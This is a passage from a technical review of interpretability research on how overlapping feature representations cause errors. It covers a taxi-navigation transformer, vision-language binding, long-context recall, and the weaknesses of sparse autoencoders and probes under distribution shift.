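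The model's top prediction was a legal move almost every time. But when Vafa and colleagues sampled origins and destinations from across the map, about 20% of the rides it generated were invalid. They drew the street map that these rides implied, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Correct rides with random errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so random mistakes couldn't explain the result. In another test, they replaced 75% of the model's moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, and it completed only about half of the rides. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map.

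### Evidence for an accurate map

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked for the map inside the same model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations at layer 18 over rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. This gave 4,516 directions. On new rides, choosing the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations identified the taxi's position 99.7% of the time.

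These directions are in superposition. The layer has 1,600 dimensions, but 244 of them account for 90% of the variance among the directions. A direction's overlap with its nearest neighbour averages 0.67, compared with about 0.23 for 4,516 random directions in 244 dimensions. Training has therefore placed the directions for some intersections much closer together than the crowding requires.

The model also uses the directions to choose its moves. In a "teleportation" test, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction of the taxi's intersection from the activations and added that of another intersection one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the move from the new position to the destination in more than half of the trials. The model encodes streets too. Linear probes used the activations during a ride to predict which intersection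 each legal move would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections held out from the probes' training.

Two other mechanisms matter for the failures. The model tracks its position by reading the positions it stored over recent moves. Erasing all of these stored positions on rides of 27–34 moves reduced the accuracy of the position readout from 99.8% to 14.8%. A separate circular representation encodes the direction to the destination. Without it, the model still made legal moves more than 99% of the time but rarely reached distant destinations.

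### What changes on long rides

The incoherent map came from what Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test. Training rides are random walks, which often double back, so the destination is typically only nine moves from the origin. In the stress test it is typically 32 moves away, and the model still meanders as its training rides did. As a result, states that are both deep into a ride (at least 60 moves) and far from the destination (at least 20 moves) make up 5.4% of the total in the stress test, compared with 0.1% in training.

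The model reached the destination on 81% of stress rides and made an illegal move on 8.5%. Deep-and-far states produced 57% of the illegal moves, and an illegal move was about 24 times as likely in those states as elsewhere. If each kind of state had the same error rate in training as on the stress rides, the change in the mix of states alone would slightly more than double the overall rate of illegal moves. The loss formula for frozen weights describes this effect, with deep-and-far states corresponding to inputs with many active features.

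To see what goes wrong in these states, the researchers measured activation strength along the true intersection's direction (the signal) and along other intersections' directions (the noise). Noise grows with the number of moves taken. The signal is usually weaker when the destination is far away, but it drops much more sharply in deep-and-far states. The signal is also weaker at intersections whose directions overlap with many others.

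A rough calculation shows how overlap contributes to the failures. Where the model locates itself reliably, the signal is typically above 400 and the noise about 50, in arbitrary units. Suppose the signal falls to 360, the noise is 56, and the noise is normally distributed and equally strong in every direction. An intersection whose direction is at right angles to the true one's would read higher only if its noise were 6.4 standard deviations above average, which practically never happens. An intersection with an overlap of 0.65 already receives 65% of the true signal, so it needs only about three standard deviations to read higher.

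### Four kinds of failure

Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves from the stress test by the state of the position readout just before each one.

In a fatal slip, the wrong intersection has the highest readout, and its direction overlaps with the true intersection's by more than 0.2. The model then makes a move that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the true one. In a silent slip, the true intersection still has the highest readout, but other active intersections make illegal moves more likely. In full corruption, the signal is so weak (a median of 171) that the intersection with the highest readout is usually unrelated to the true one. Their directions typically overlap by 0.08, about the average for any two intersections. Give-up slips happen late in a ride, when a feature that promotes stopping becomes active and the activations grow unusually large.

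The table gives each type's share of the illegal moves in the stress test and in a repeat of the detour test. The last column shows how much of the probability of an illegal move disappeared in the stress test when the researchers removed the noise and kept the true signal.

| Failure | Stress test | Detour test | Reduction from removing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | 33% | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | 9% | 90% |
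| Full corruption | 29% | 49% | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | 9% | 74% |

Most of the remaining stress-test cases were unlucky draws, in which the model had given illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%.

Strengthening the true signal reduced the probability by 56% for fatal slips and 75% for full corruption. Removing only the strongest wrong intersection reduced it by 55% for fatal slips and 34% for full corruption. Weakening the true signal and adding noise caused illegal moves in states where the model had located itself correctly.

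These repairs show that a corrupted position readout causes most of the illegal moves, but not what corrupted it. Removing the noise requires knowing the true intersection, so the edit gives the model a clean representation of it. That should help whether the corruption came from overlapping features or something else.

The definition of a silent slip is also loose, because it only requires the illegal move to be legal at one of the roughly 12 wrong intersections with the highest readouts. A random intersection permits the move in 32% of cases, so at least one of 12 random intersections would almost always permit it. The 90% reduction from removing noise is much better evidence that other intersections' directions are involved.

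In a final experiment, the researchers added the true intersection's direction to the activations after every move. This reduced the share of stress-test rides with an illegal move from 8.5% to 2.7%. In the detour test, without the edit, the model made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides and stopped in the wrong place on another 11%. The edit raised the share of successful rides from 63% to 72%, so the better position signal prevented only about a quarter of the failures.

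### Why many slips do no harm

The model often mistakes one intersection for another without making an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues attribute this to how the directions are arranged. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups, each with the same set of legal moves, and found that 91% of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. They call this affordance packing, because an intersection's affordances are the moves the taxi can legally make there.

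Small errors in the activations are most likely to make the model confuse intersections represented by similar directions, and these tend to have the same legal moves. In slips from which the model recovered, the wrong direction typically had an overlap of 0.65 with the true one, and the two intersections had the same legal moves. In fatal slips, the typical overlap was 0.38, and the intersections shared only a third of their legal moves. After a harmless slip, the model still has the wrong position, but the positions stored over previous moves can correct it. In the stress test, the model recovered from 68% of its slips within five moves.

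This overlap makes the right feature harder to read, unlike the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" in the word network. However, most of the resulting errors don't affect the next move.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found similar grouping in models trained on the board game Othello and saw it as a weakness. When they trained one of these models further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. Models that relied more on the actual board did better when retrained for other tasks. Both views can be correct, since grouping keeps the information needed to choose a legal next move but loses information that another task may need.

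The grouping may not have formed originally to protect against interference. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller model through training and found that it learned which moves were legal before it could reliably tell intersections apart. The grouping peaked early, at 98% of intersections, and fell to 89% as the directions spread out.

### How well the frequency account fits

The failures partly fit the account in which a network's weights stay fixed while the statistics of its inputs change. Long rides and distant destinations both occur in training but rarely together. The stress test changes how often they are combined, and most of the illegal moves occur when both are present. In fatal slips, about a quarter of the cases, the overlap between two directions clearly contributes to the error.

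The weaker signal needs a separate explanation. When Beckmann and colleagues changed only a ride's destination, from a nearby intersection to a distant one, the signal weakened in 87% of cases. They suspect the model learned this adjustment but don't know its purpose. They also don't identify what produces the noise. It varies from visit to visit and isn't concentrated on nearby intersections, so it could come from other features or from errors in the model's computation.

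Overlap between intersections doesn't explain full corruption either. At a signal of 171 and the same noise as before, about five of the other 4,515 intersections would read higher than the true one by chance, even if all of them were at right angles to it. Full corruption accounts for 29% of illegal moves in the stress test and 49% in the detour test.

Too little training is a strong rival explanation for the failures. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained narrower models on the same random walks. They went through the data six times because performance hadn't leveled off after one pass. One of their models also learned to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues measured position directions and slips in these models too.

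| Model | Training tokens | Dimensions with 90% of variance | Average angle to nearest direction | Moves with a slip in the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,600 dimensions | 4.7 billion | 244 | 48° | 1.52% |
| Narrower, 384 dimensions | 28.4 billion | 210 | 47° | 0.56% |
| Narrower, also predicts its next state | 28.4 billion | 183 | 42° | 0.24% |

The models with the most tightly packed directions slipped least. Teoh and colleagues also found that making their models wider hardly improved performance, while making them deeper helped a lot. If a shortage of dimensions were the main problem, width should have helped more than depth. The models differ in several respects, so this comparison doesn't rule out interference, but it suggests that the amount of overlap matters less than how reliably a model activates the right direction. Beckmann and colleagues suggest, but haven't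 tried, adding deep-and-far states to the training data. An improvement would fit both explanations, since the model would get more practice at tracking its position and could also rearrange its directions.

Poor planning is another possible cause of failed rides, and it could explain some of those that end in the wrong place without an illegal move. Teoh and colleagues limited their tests to destinations at most 50 moves away because longer routes require more planning than the training rides do.

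The evidence for an accurate map comes mainly from models trained on random walks. Vafa and colleagues also trained two models on shortest or nearly shortest routes. In those models, the same method could reliably identify the taxi's position at fewer than a fifth of the intersections, so their failures may well come from a poor map.

Even for the random-walk model, the evidence comes from one synthetic task with a fixed set of places and exact rules. The taxi is at only one intersection at a time, so exactly one position feature should be active. The stress test changes how well the model recovers that feature, whereas a density shift in language or images would make many features correctly active at once.

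## Vision and language models given many similar items at once

Researchers can approximate a density shift in a large model by giving it a crowded photograph or a long list of facts. Most of these tests add items and count the model's mistakes, and a few also measure how much the items' representations overlap. The results depend a lot on whether the model must combine the items in one activation vector or can keep them at separate positions in the input.

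### Which colour goes with which shape

Suppose a network represents an image by adding up one direction for each property it contains. A green X and a yellow triangle give the sum green + X + yellow + triangle. A yellow X and a green triangle give the same sum, so no decoder can tell the two images apart. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the difficulty of keeping track of which property belongs to which object. Extra dimensions don't solve it, because the sums are equal even if all four directions are at right angles. A network could give every combination its own direction, but eight colours and eight shapes would then need 64 directions instead of 16.

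People usually avoid the problem by looking at one object at a time. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that take both images and text make the mistakes people make at a glance. They used GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all now several generations old. The models' counting accuracy was high for up to five objects and fell sharply from six onward.

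The models' failures depended on which features the objects shared as well as on how many objects there were. In a search test, the models had to say whether an image contained a particular object among 4 to 50 others. They were always right when the target differed in colour from everything else. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. When the models described whole scenes, they made the most errors in scenes with many trios such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. The colours and shapes in such a trio can recombine into a yellow X that isn't there.

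### Overlap inside vision-language models

Campbell and colleagues inferred interference from the models' answers. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the activations of three open models: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They found a direction for each object, such as a red square, by averaging activations, as Beckmann and colleagues did for street intersections.

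To check whether the models use these directions, the researchers replaced one with another, as in the navigation model's teleportation test. Swapping colour directions made the models report the new colour in 85% to 96% of attempts on ordinary photographs. Swapping whole combinations, such as a red square for a blue triangle, worked 78% of the time in Qwen and 75% in Gemma, but only 36% in InternVL.

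Objects that shared a colour or shape had more similar directions. Savietto and colleagues gave the models search images with 2 to 40 shapes, measured how similar the target's direction was to that of the closest distractor, and grouped the trials by this similarity. Across the groups, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present, and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. When a distractor was more similar to the target, the models more often missed targets that were there and reported targets that weren't.

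These correlations probably overstate how well overlap predicts individual errors, because grouping the trials removes most of the variation between them. The similarity score is also nearly the same as a label for whether a distractor shares a property with the target, and Campbell and colleagues had already found that shared properties matter. The score also partly reflects the number of objects, because an image with more objects is more likely to contain a close match.

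A colour-matching task separates the models' geometry from ordinary resemblance somewhat better. The models chose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest to a given colour. Similarity between colour directions correlated with the models' confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on a standard colour wheel. However, both measures predicted the chosen square in roughly 70% of trials.

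The 36 combinations of colour and shape in the experiments would easily fit at right angles in the models' 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain their overlap. But if a model represents "red square" as the sum of a red direction and a square direction, it overlaps with "red circle" because both include the red direction. If the directions are equally strong and at right angles, the cosine similarity is 0.5. Savietto and colleagues see this overlap as the downside of generalisation, since a single direction for red lets a model recognise red objects of any shape. The effect on a readout is the same as in the toy models, but a wider layer wouldn't remove this overlap.

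### How attention keeps items apart

A transformer divides an image into patches and a text into tokens, and computes a separate activation vector for each, so it doesn't have to fit a whole scene or document into one vector. Features at different positions can't interfere until a mechanism called attention mixes them. To bring information to one position, attention scores every position by its relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what the positions contain.

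Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much information this separation preserves in DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer. Besides its patch vectors, the model has a summary token, a single vector for the whole image. Each test image contained 18 objects, and probes had to identify which of 64 possible colour and shape combinations were present. The best probe on the summary token recovered 48.5% of this information, while a probe that used attention over the patch vectors recovered 92.2%.

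Probes on the summary token and probes on the patch vectors were about equally good at listing the colours and shapes in an image. The summary token therefore represents which properties are present but loses much of the information about which colour goes with which shape. Some of the patch vectors' advantage may come from containing far more numbers. Probes also measure what information is available, which may differ from what the model uses.

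A short calculation shows why attention can cope with so many items. Suppose n competing positions all score g below the right one. The right position then gets a weight of

1 / (1 + n e^(−g))

To reach a weight of 99%, the gap g must be about 6.9 with ten competitors and 13.4 with 7,000, so it only about doubles when the number of competitors grows 700-fold. If the model instead gave each item a random direction and added them all into one vector, the interference would grow about 26-fold.

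Attention singles out a target less well when the other items resemble it. If each matching property adds 5 to an item's score, a target green L among 49 blue Hs gets 99.8% of the attention weight. It gets 75% among 49 red Ls and green Ts, and 97% when there are only five of them. These numbers are illustrative, but they follow the pattern Campbell and colleagues found.

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen2.5-VL's attention while it searched for an object. Its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a colour or shape with the target. They then fine-tuned the model to write down each object's coordinates before answering, after which it paid more attention to the target and much less to distractors. For comparison, they trained another version to answer immediately.

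The pointing version and the immediate-answer version both learned to search images that contained at most one target. Only the pointing version remained accurate when there were several, although extra targets should make the task easier. In a counting test, both versions trained on images with up to ten objects. The pointing version also did well on 11 to 15 objects, while the immediate-answer version's accuracy fell to 0%. This comparison is less fair than the search one, because the immediate-answer version had never had to give a number above ten, whereas the pointing version numbers the objects as it goes.

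Apart from overlap, counting may also be difficult because attention takes an average, which is the same for six identical items as for twelve unless something else indicates how many there are. Campbell and colleagues found that models were worst at counting identical objects and attribute this to interference, but identical objects have no differences in colour or shape to mix up.

When features become more common, interference depends on how many are active at one position, which can be far fewer than in the whole input. In a clinical abstract, the gene, the drug and the dose are at different tokens, although later layers may bring some of them together. Features of the whole passage, such as its language, are instead active throughout it. A long input shouldn't cause interference by itself, but it may if many positions match a query equally well or the model has to combine many items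 in one step.

### Seven thousand facts in one prompt

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, expected similar facts to interfere with one another in a long prompt. They filled prompts with invented measurements of how strongly numbered compounds bind to numbered targets, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for individual values. With 7,000 facts filling 97.5% of its context window, the model answered every question correctly.

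A separate test used 1,000 facts designed to be easily confused. They combined 20 drugs with ten mutations in each of five gene families, so many differed only in the mutation named. Claude again answered every question correctly.

Zahn and Chana asked only 30 questions in each of five runs at 7,000 facts, so the perfect score there is consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%. One run got one of its 30 questions wrong at 3,000 facts and again at 5,000. Even so, the results rule out any severe general limit on how many facts this model can look up in a prompt.

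Tests that ask language models to recall one of many similar facts are weaker evidence about superposition. Each question names identifiers that together match only one fact, so attention can find the right position, and the model never has to represent thousands of facts in one vector. Systems that add every fact to a fixed-size memory perform far worse. Zahn and Chana cite earlier experiments in which such memories recalled 30–45% of similar facts when they stored 20, and only 5–7% when they stored 75.

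GPT-4o did much worse on the same prompts, but interference may not be the reason. With 1,000 facts, it scored 93% in one run and 0% in the other four. Zahn and Chana suggest that it may have reached a length limit or refused to answer, since interference would normally cause a more gradual decline.

### Values that keep changing

Looking up a fact is harder when the prompt contains many outdated versions of it. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream in which 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "tools", repeatedly received new values, then asked for the latest value of some or all of the keys. With 125 updates per key, the stream contained 5,750 key-value pairs, not many fewer than Zahn and Chana's 7,000 facts. But each key's name matches 125 positions, and only their order shows which one is current.

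In one experiment, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and changed only how many keys the models had to track. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost 100% of the time with two keys and less than 5% of the time with 46. In their other experiments, wrong answers were usually earlier values of the same key, though at very high loads the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

Wang and Sun conclude that tracked keys compete for a limited capacity to resist interference. Competition between a key's own values can't explain the drop in accuracy, because each key has the same number of outdated values however many others the model has to report. But they infer the limited capacity from accuracy, and the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The instructions name the tracked keys before the stream begins, which may change how the model processes it. The answer also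 grows from two values to 46. Telling a model to track all 46 keys and then asking for only one would separate the effect of tracking from that of a long answer.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. With 300 values per key, average accuracy was 25% for first values and 3% for latest ones. The inputs were identical, so the amount of material can't explain the difference. Models with more parameters recalled first values better, but not clearly the latest ones.

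Some newer models did far better than these averages. Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy at all loads, from 3 to 300 values per key, into one score. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 95% of the maximum score for first values and 91% for latest ones. GPT-5 reached 99% for first values but only about half the maximum for latest ones. The older reasoning model o1 reached 99% for first values and 12% for latest ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are the newest models in any of these tests, and both have stronger successors.

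Chattaraj and Raj suggest that larger models keep first values better because they can store them in directions that are closer to perpendicular. They didn't measure any directions, and attention that favours early tokens could also explain part of the pattern.

### Many instructions at once

Instructions seem more likely to interfere with each other than isolated facts, because a model may have to apply many of them while it writes. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on a deliberately simple task, copying a meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. Kutomanov varied the number of rules, the length of the text and the share of words to replace, and used about 640,000 replacements to estimate the separate effect of each.

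The model could handle 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. Its accuracy therefore depends on how often it has to apply the rules as well as on how many there are. Kutomanov measured only the output, so the limit could come from interference, errors that accumulate as the model writes, or both.

Tests with more varied instructions also show a decline. In IFScale, which Kutomanov describes in a review of earlier work, models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of them. In a test by Eliav, also described in the review, five models almost never followed all 80 rules in a single answer. This result is consistent with high accuracy on each rule, since a model that follows each rule 95% of the time, with independent errors, would follow all 80 in only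 1.7% of its answers.

### Measurements inside language models

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters look up items in lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". A model can find what Joe loves from the position of his entry in the list, from the link between "Joe" and "jam", or from a direct pointer to "jam". To tell these methods apart, the researchers copied activations from a run on one list into a run on another, using lists for which each method would give a different answer.

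Position worked well for the first and last entries but poorly for those in between. In a list of 20, it determined only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers for middle entries, and many of the other answers came from nearby entries. Probes also distinguished the middle entries less accurately as the list grew. To check whether the length of the text was responsible, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to shorter lists until they were as long as the list of 20. The results still depended mainly on the number of entries.

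This is what interference between overlapping position codes would look like, and it is one of the few times researchers have measured it inside a language model with length held fixed. It doesn't have to cause wrong answers, because in ordinary use the three routes usually point to the same entry. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other routes, Gemma 2 2B consistently chose the right entry. Adding 10,000 tokens of filler also made the position signal almost disappear for the first half of the list, except for the first entry.

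Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, directly tested whether overlap between activation vectors predicts individual errors. They gave seven open models prompts that listed several entities with a task for each, followed by 256 tokens of unrelated text and a question about one entity's task. They then tried to predict errors from that entity's place in the list and from the overlap between the entities' vectors.

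Given one wrong and one right answer, a predictor based on place in the list identified the wrong one 59% to 84% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Also using overlap improved this by less than half a percentage point in every model. When a model gave the wrong task, that task belonged to the entity with the most similar vector in 12% to 19% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

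Across 29 open models, however, those whose entity vectors overlapped less could recall more assignments, with a correlation of −0.52 between overlap and recall. But the models came from only ten families, and newer models tended to have both less overlap and better recall, so the correlation may reflect other improvements in training.

The prediction test is the clearest evidence against overlap as the cause of these errors, but it covers only one place where overlap could occur. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured each entity's vector at its name, before the task appeared in the text. That vector can't contain the task, although it may help the model find the task later. Vectors at later tokens, where the model can combine the name with the task, may overlap differently.

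## Sparse autoencoders and probes in unfamiliar domains

Most measurements of overlap inside a model depend on probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which can fail on new kinds of input even if the model still works. If another method can recover a concept from the same activations, the model has kept the information and the probe or SAE has failed. If every method fails, the model may have lost the concept, or nobody may have tried the right method yet.

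### How an SAE depends on its training data

An SAE's encoder computes latents from an activation vector, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most latents at zero. Some SAEs keep latents at zero by penalizing their activity. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, such as 40, on every input and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero.

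A change in how many concepts are active at once can cause problems for all of these designs. If a passage activates 60 concepts, a TopK SAE that keeps 40 latents has to leave some concepts out or use latents that stand for several at once. On a passage with ten concepts, it still activates 40 latents, so many of them may be noise. A JumpReLU SAE can activate more latents on denser passages, but its thresholds were fitted to the interference in its training data, so when interference increases, more latents for absent features can cross them.

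The dictionary also depends on how common each concept was in the SAE's training data. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and a latent for a rare concept does little to reduce the training loss. So an SAE trained on general text may have no latent for a term that appears on every page of a legal archive.

Dictionary directions can interfere just as a model's features do. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* measures the interference between two latents by multiplying the overlap of their directions, the share of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their values on those inputs. In the paper's most constrained SAEs, training mainly separated latents that were often active together, while overlap across the whole dictionary increased. A combination shift can therefore activate two strongly overlapping latents together.

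An SAE's biases also reflect which latents accompany each other. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the bias of latent i comes out close to

b_i ≈ −Σ (d_i · d_j) × (average value of latent j when latent i is active)

where d_i is the dictionary direction of latent i and the sum runs over the other latents. Suppose three neighbours usually accompany a latent, each with an overlap of 0.1 and a value of 1. They add 0.3 to its readout, and the bias subtracts 0.3. In a domain where nine such neighbours accompany it, the latent reads 0.6 too high. If it appears without any of them, it reads 0.3 too low, and a threshold might then remove it completely. This example is an inference from the formula, as the paper's main experiments don't use shifted data.

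### Probes on eight shifted datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes that read SAE latents with probes that read raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, and took activations mainly from Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE probe, they chose the latents whose average values differed most between the two answers and fitted a logistic regression to them.

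Eight of the tasks included tests on shifted data. Two test sets contained harder examples of grammar and logical entailment, three changed the language of the text, and three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression on the raw activations. Both kinds of probe started from the same activations, so those activations still contained information that the SAE probes failed to use.

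Some of that gap would exist without any distribution shift. In one comparison on ordinary test data, SAE probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of datasets.

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the failures under shift. One was that the probes relied on irrelevant latents that happened to help in training. They tested this by removing latents that a language model had judged irrelevant. This raised the AUC (the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

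The other explanation was that even the relevant latents did not carry over to the new data. For example, one latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations (0.5 is chance). When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

The latent seems to represent the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room, which would explain this result without interference. The dictionary may contain latents for other languages, but a probe fitted to English text would give them little or no weight.

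### A pair of concepts missing from training

Barin Pacela and colleagues found that plain linear probes also have weaknesses when they tested them on a pair of concepts that never appeared together in training. In their test, three concepts share two dimensions, and each takes a value between 0 and 1 when it is active. Concept 2 appears with concept 1 or concept 3 in training, while the test pairs concepts 1 and 3. The probe has to decide whether the value of concept 1 is above 0.5.

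Suppose the three directions have length one and lie 120 degrees apart. To be right on all the training data, a probe can use a direction s that gives 1 for concept 1 and 0 for concept 2. Because the three concept directions add up to zero, s must give −1 for concept 3. The readout on the new pair is therefore

s · h = z_1 − z_3

where z_1 and z_3 are the values of concepts 1 and 3. In training, the −1 did no harm because concept 3 only appeared when concept 1 was absent, and the right answer was then "no" anyway. On the new pair, concept 3 cancels concept 1. If z_1 is 0.9 and z_3 is 0.6, the readout is 0.3 and the probe wrongly answers "no". If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, it misses three quarters of the cases in which concept 1 is above 0.5.

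Barin Pacela and colleagues derive the probe's accuracy for other angles, with concept 1's direction twice as long as the others. At 120 degrees the accuracy is 75%. It approaches 100% as the directions of concepts 2 and 3 become opposite, and 50% as the directions of concepts 1 and 2 become opposite. All the errors in their analysis are misses, because they only consider arrangements in which no two pairs of concepts can produce the same activations. In other arrangements, the readout for concept 3 can be positive, and the probe then gives false alarms.

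Sparse coding, which runs a new search for every input as basis pursuit does, recovered the concepts in the new pair. An SAE instead assigned every input with the new pair to a combination from training, even after a larger encoder made its reconstruction of the training pairs nearly perfect.

The larger experiments used between 50 and 10,000 concepts, usually with ten active at once. With 100 concepts, the activations had 47 dimensions. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half during testing. The second-half concepts also appeared in training, but without concept 1, so only the combinations were new in testing.

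Per-input sparse coding with the true directions was about 97% accurate, whatever the number of concepts. With up to 500 concepts, it was 92% accurate when it learned the directions from data, compared with 83% for a linear probe. Probes on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over probes on raw activations.

To find out which part of the SAE was at fault, the researchers kept its dictionary but replaced its encoder with a per-input search. For most SAEs, the average correlation between each true concept and its best-matching latent stayed between 0.15 and 0.4 with either encoder, while sparse coding with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes. The search could not make up for wrong directions in the SAE's dictionary, which had an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true directions when there were 5,000 concepts. With that many concepts,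 a TopK SAE activated about the right number of latents, but only 3% of them matched concepts that were present.

Sparse coding also failed to learn a good dictionary with 10,000 concepts. Its correlation with the true concepts dropped to about 0.3, although it did almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. More data helped it in the smaller tests. With 100 concepts, sparse coding's correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000, while the SAEs stayed below 0.5 even with 100,000.

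With 100 concepts, the encoder was the weaker part of the TopK SAE that Barin Pacela and colleagues tested, although they conclude that wrong dictionary directions are the main limit overall. The SAE's dictionary directions had an average similarity of 0.93 to the true ones. A per-input search with that dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations, while the SAE's own encoder stayed below 0.5 even on familiar ones.

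The other SAEs were hardly sparse at this size. They activated about 90% of their latents when only ten of the 100 concepts were present, probably because the sparsity penalty was weak. They may therefore be poor stand-ins for the SAEs that researchers use on language models.

Barin Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from text, so they tested real models on ordinary text classification. The table shows the average accuracy across eight datasets.

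| What the classifier reads | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The methods rank in the same order as in the smaller synthetic tests, but sparse coding beats raw activations by less than 0.2 percentage points in both models. Per-input sparse coding is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 directions. Because the training and test texts came from the same distribution, the results don't show whether it would handle new combinations of concepts better in a language model.

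### What general SAEs miss in specialised text

A model may represent specialised concepts that a general SAE leaves out. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B as the models processed about 195,000 medical questions with their answers. They compared these medical SAEs with GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs trained on general text. On medical text, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations. Replacing the activations with the medical SAEs' reconstructions also did less damage to the models' predictions.

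The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. Many of the GemmaScope latents that O'Neill and colleagues list for comparison respond to general words, such as "often", "a" and "an", or forms of "get". A linear map from the activations predicted more of the GemmaScope SAEs' error than of the medical SAEs' error, which suggests that the GemmaScope SAEs had missed more features that a dictionary could represent.

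Part of the improvement may come from the format of the data. The medical SAEs were trained on exam-style questions and reconstructed activations well on the same kind of text, so some of their latents may represent its layout and standard phrases. Testing them on hospital notes would better show how much medical content they had captured.

General SAEs can also miss concepts that have little to do with specialised text. O'Neill and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, while an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. They also cite Kissane and colleagues, who found features for refusing requests in SAEs trained on chat data but not in those trained on pretraining text.

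Training a new SAE for each domain takes a lot of compute, and researchers then have to interpret its latents from scratch. SAEBoost (Koriagin and colleagues) keeps the old SAE and trains a second dictionary on whatever the first one fails to reconstruct. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that takes less compute, which keeps the encoder and adjusts only the dictionary directions.

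The geometry-adaptive method is based on the idea that a model's activations are largest along a limited set of directions, which depend on the inputs. A feature's contribution to this pattern grows with its density. When specialised concepts become common, the main directions change while the dictionary stays the same. The method estimates the new main directions from about 2,000 activations, rotates the dictionary towards them, and then adjusts the dictionary's individual directions by regression to improve the reconstruction. This took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B.

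The table shows how much the model's next-token loss changes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, so lower numbers are better.

| Model and text | Original SAE | Retrained SAE | SAEBoost | Geometry-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, newer web text | 0.0185 | 0.0375 | 0.0120 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-2 Small, financial filings | 0.0089 | 0.0065 | 0.0098 | 0.0037 |
| GPT-2 Small, prompts that induce hallucinations | 0.0406 | 0.0300 | 0.0448 | 0.0017 |
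| Pythia-1.4B, newer web text | 0.0216 | 0.0563 | 0.0211 | 0.0207 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.0170 | 0.0261 | 0.0152 | 0.0098 |
| Pythia-1.4B, prompts that induce hallucinations | 0.0252 | 0.0209 | 0.0166 | 0.0163 |

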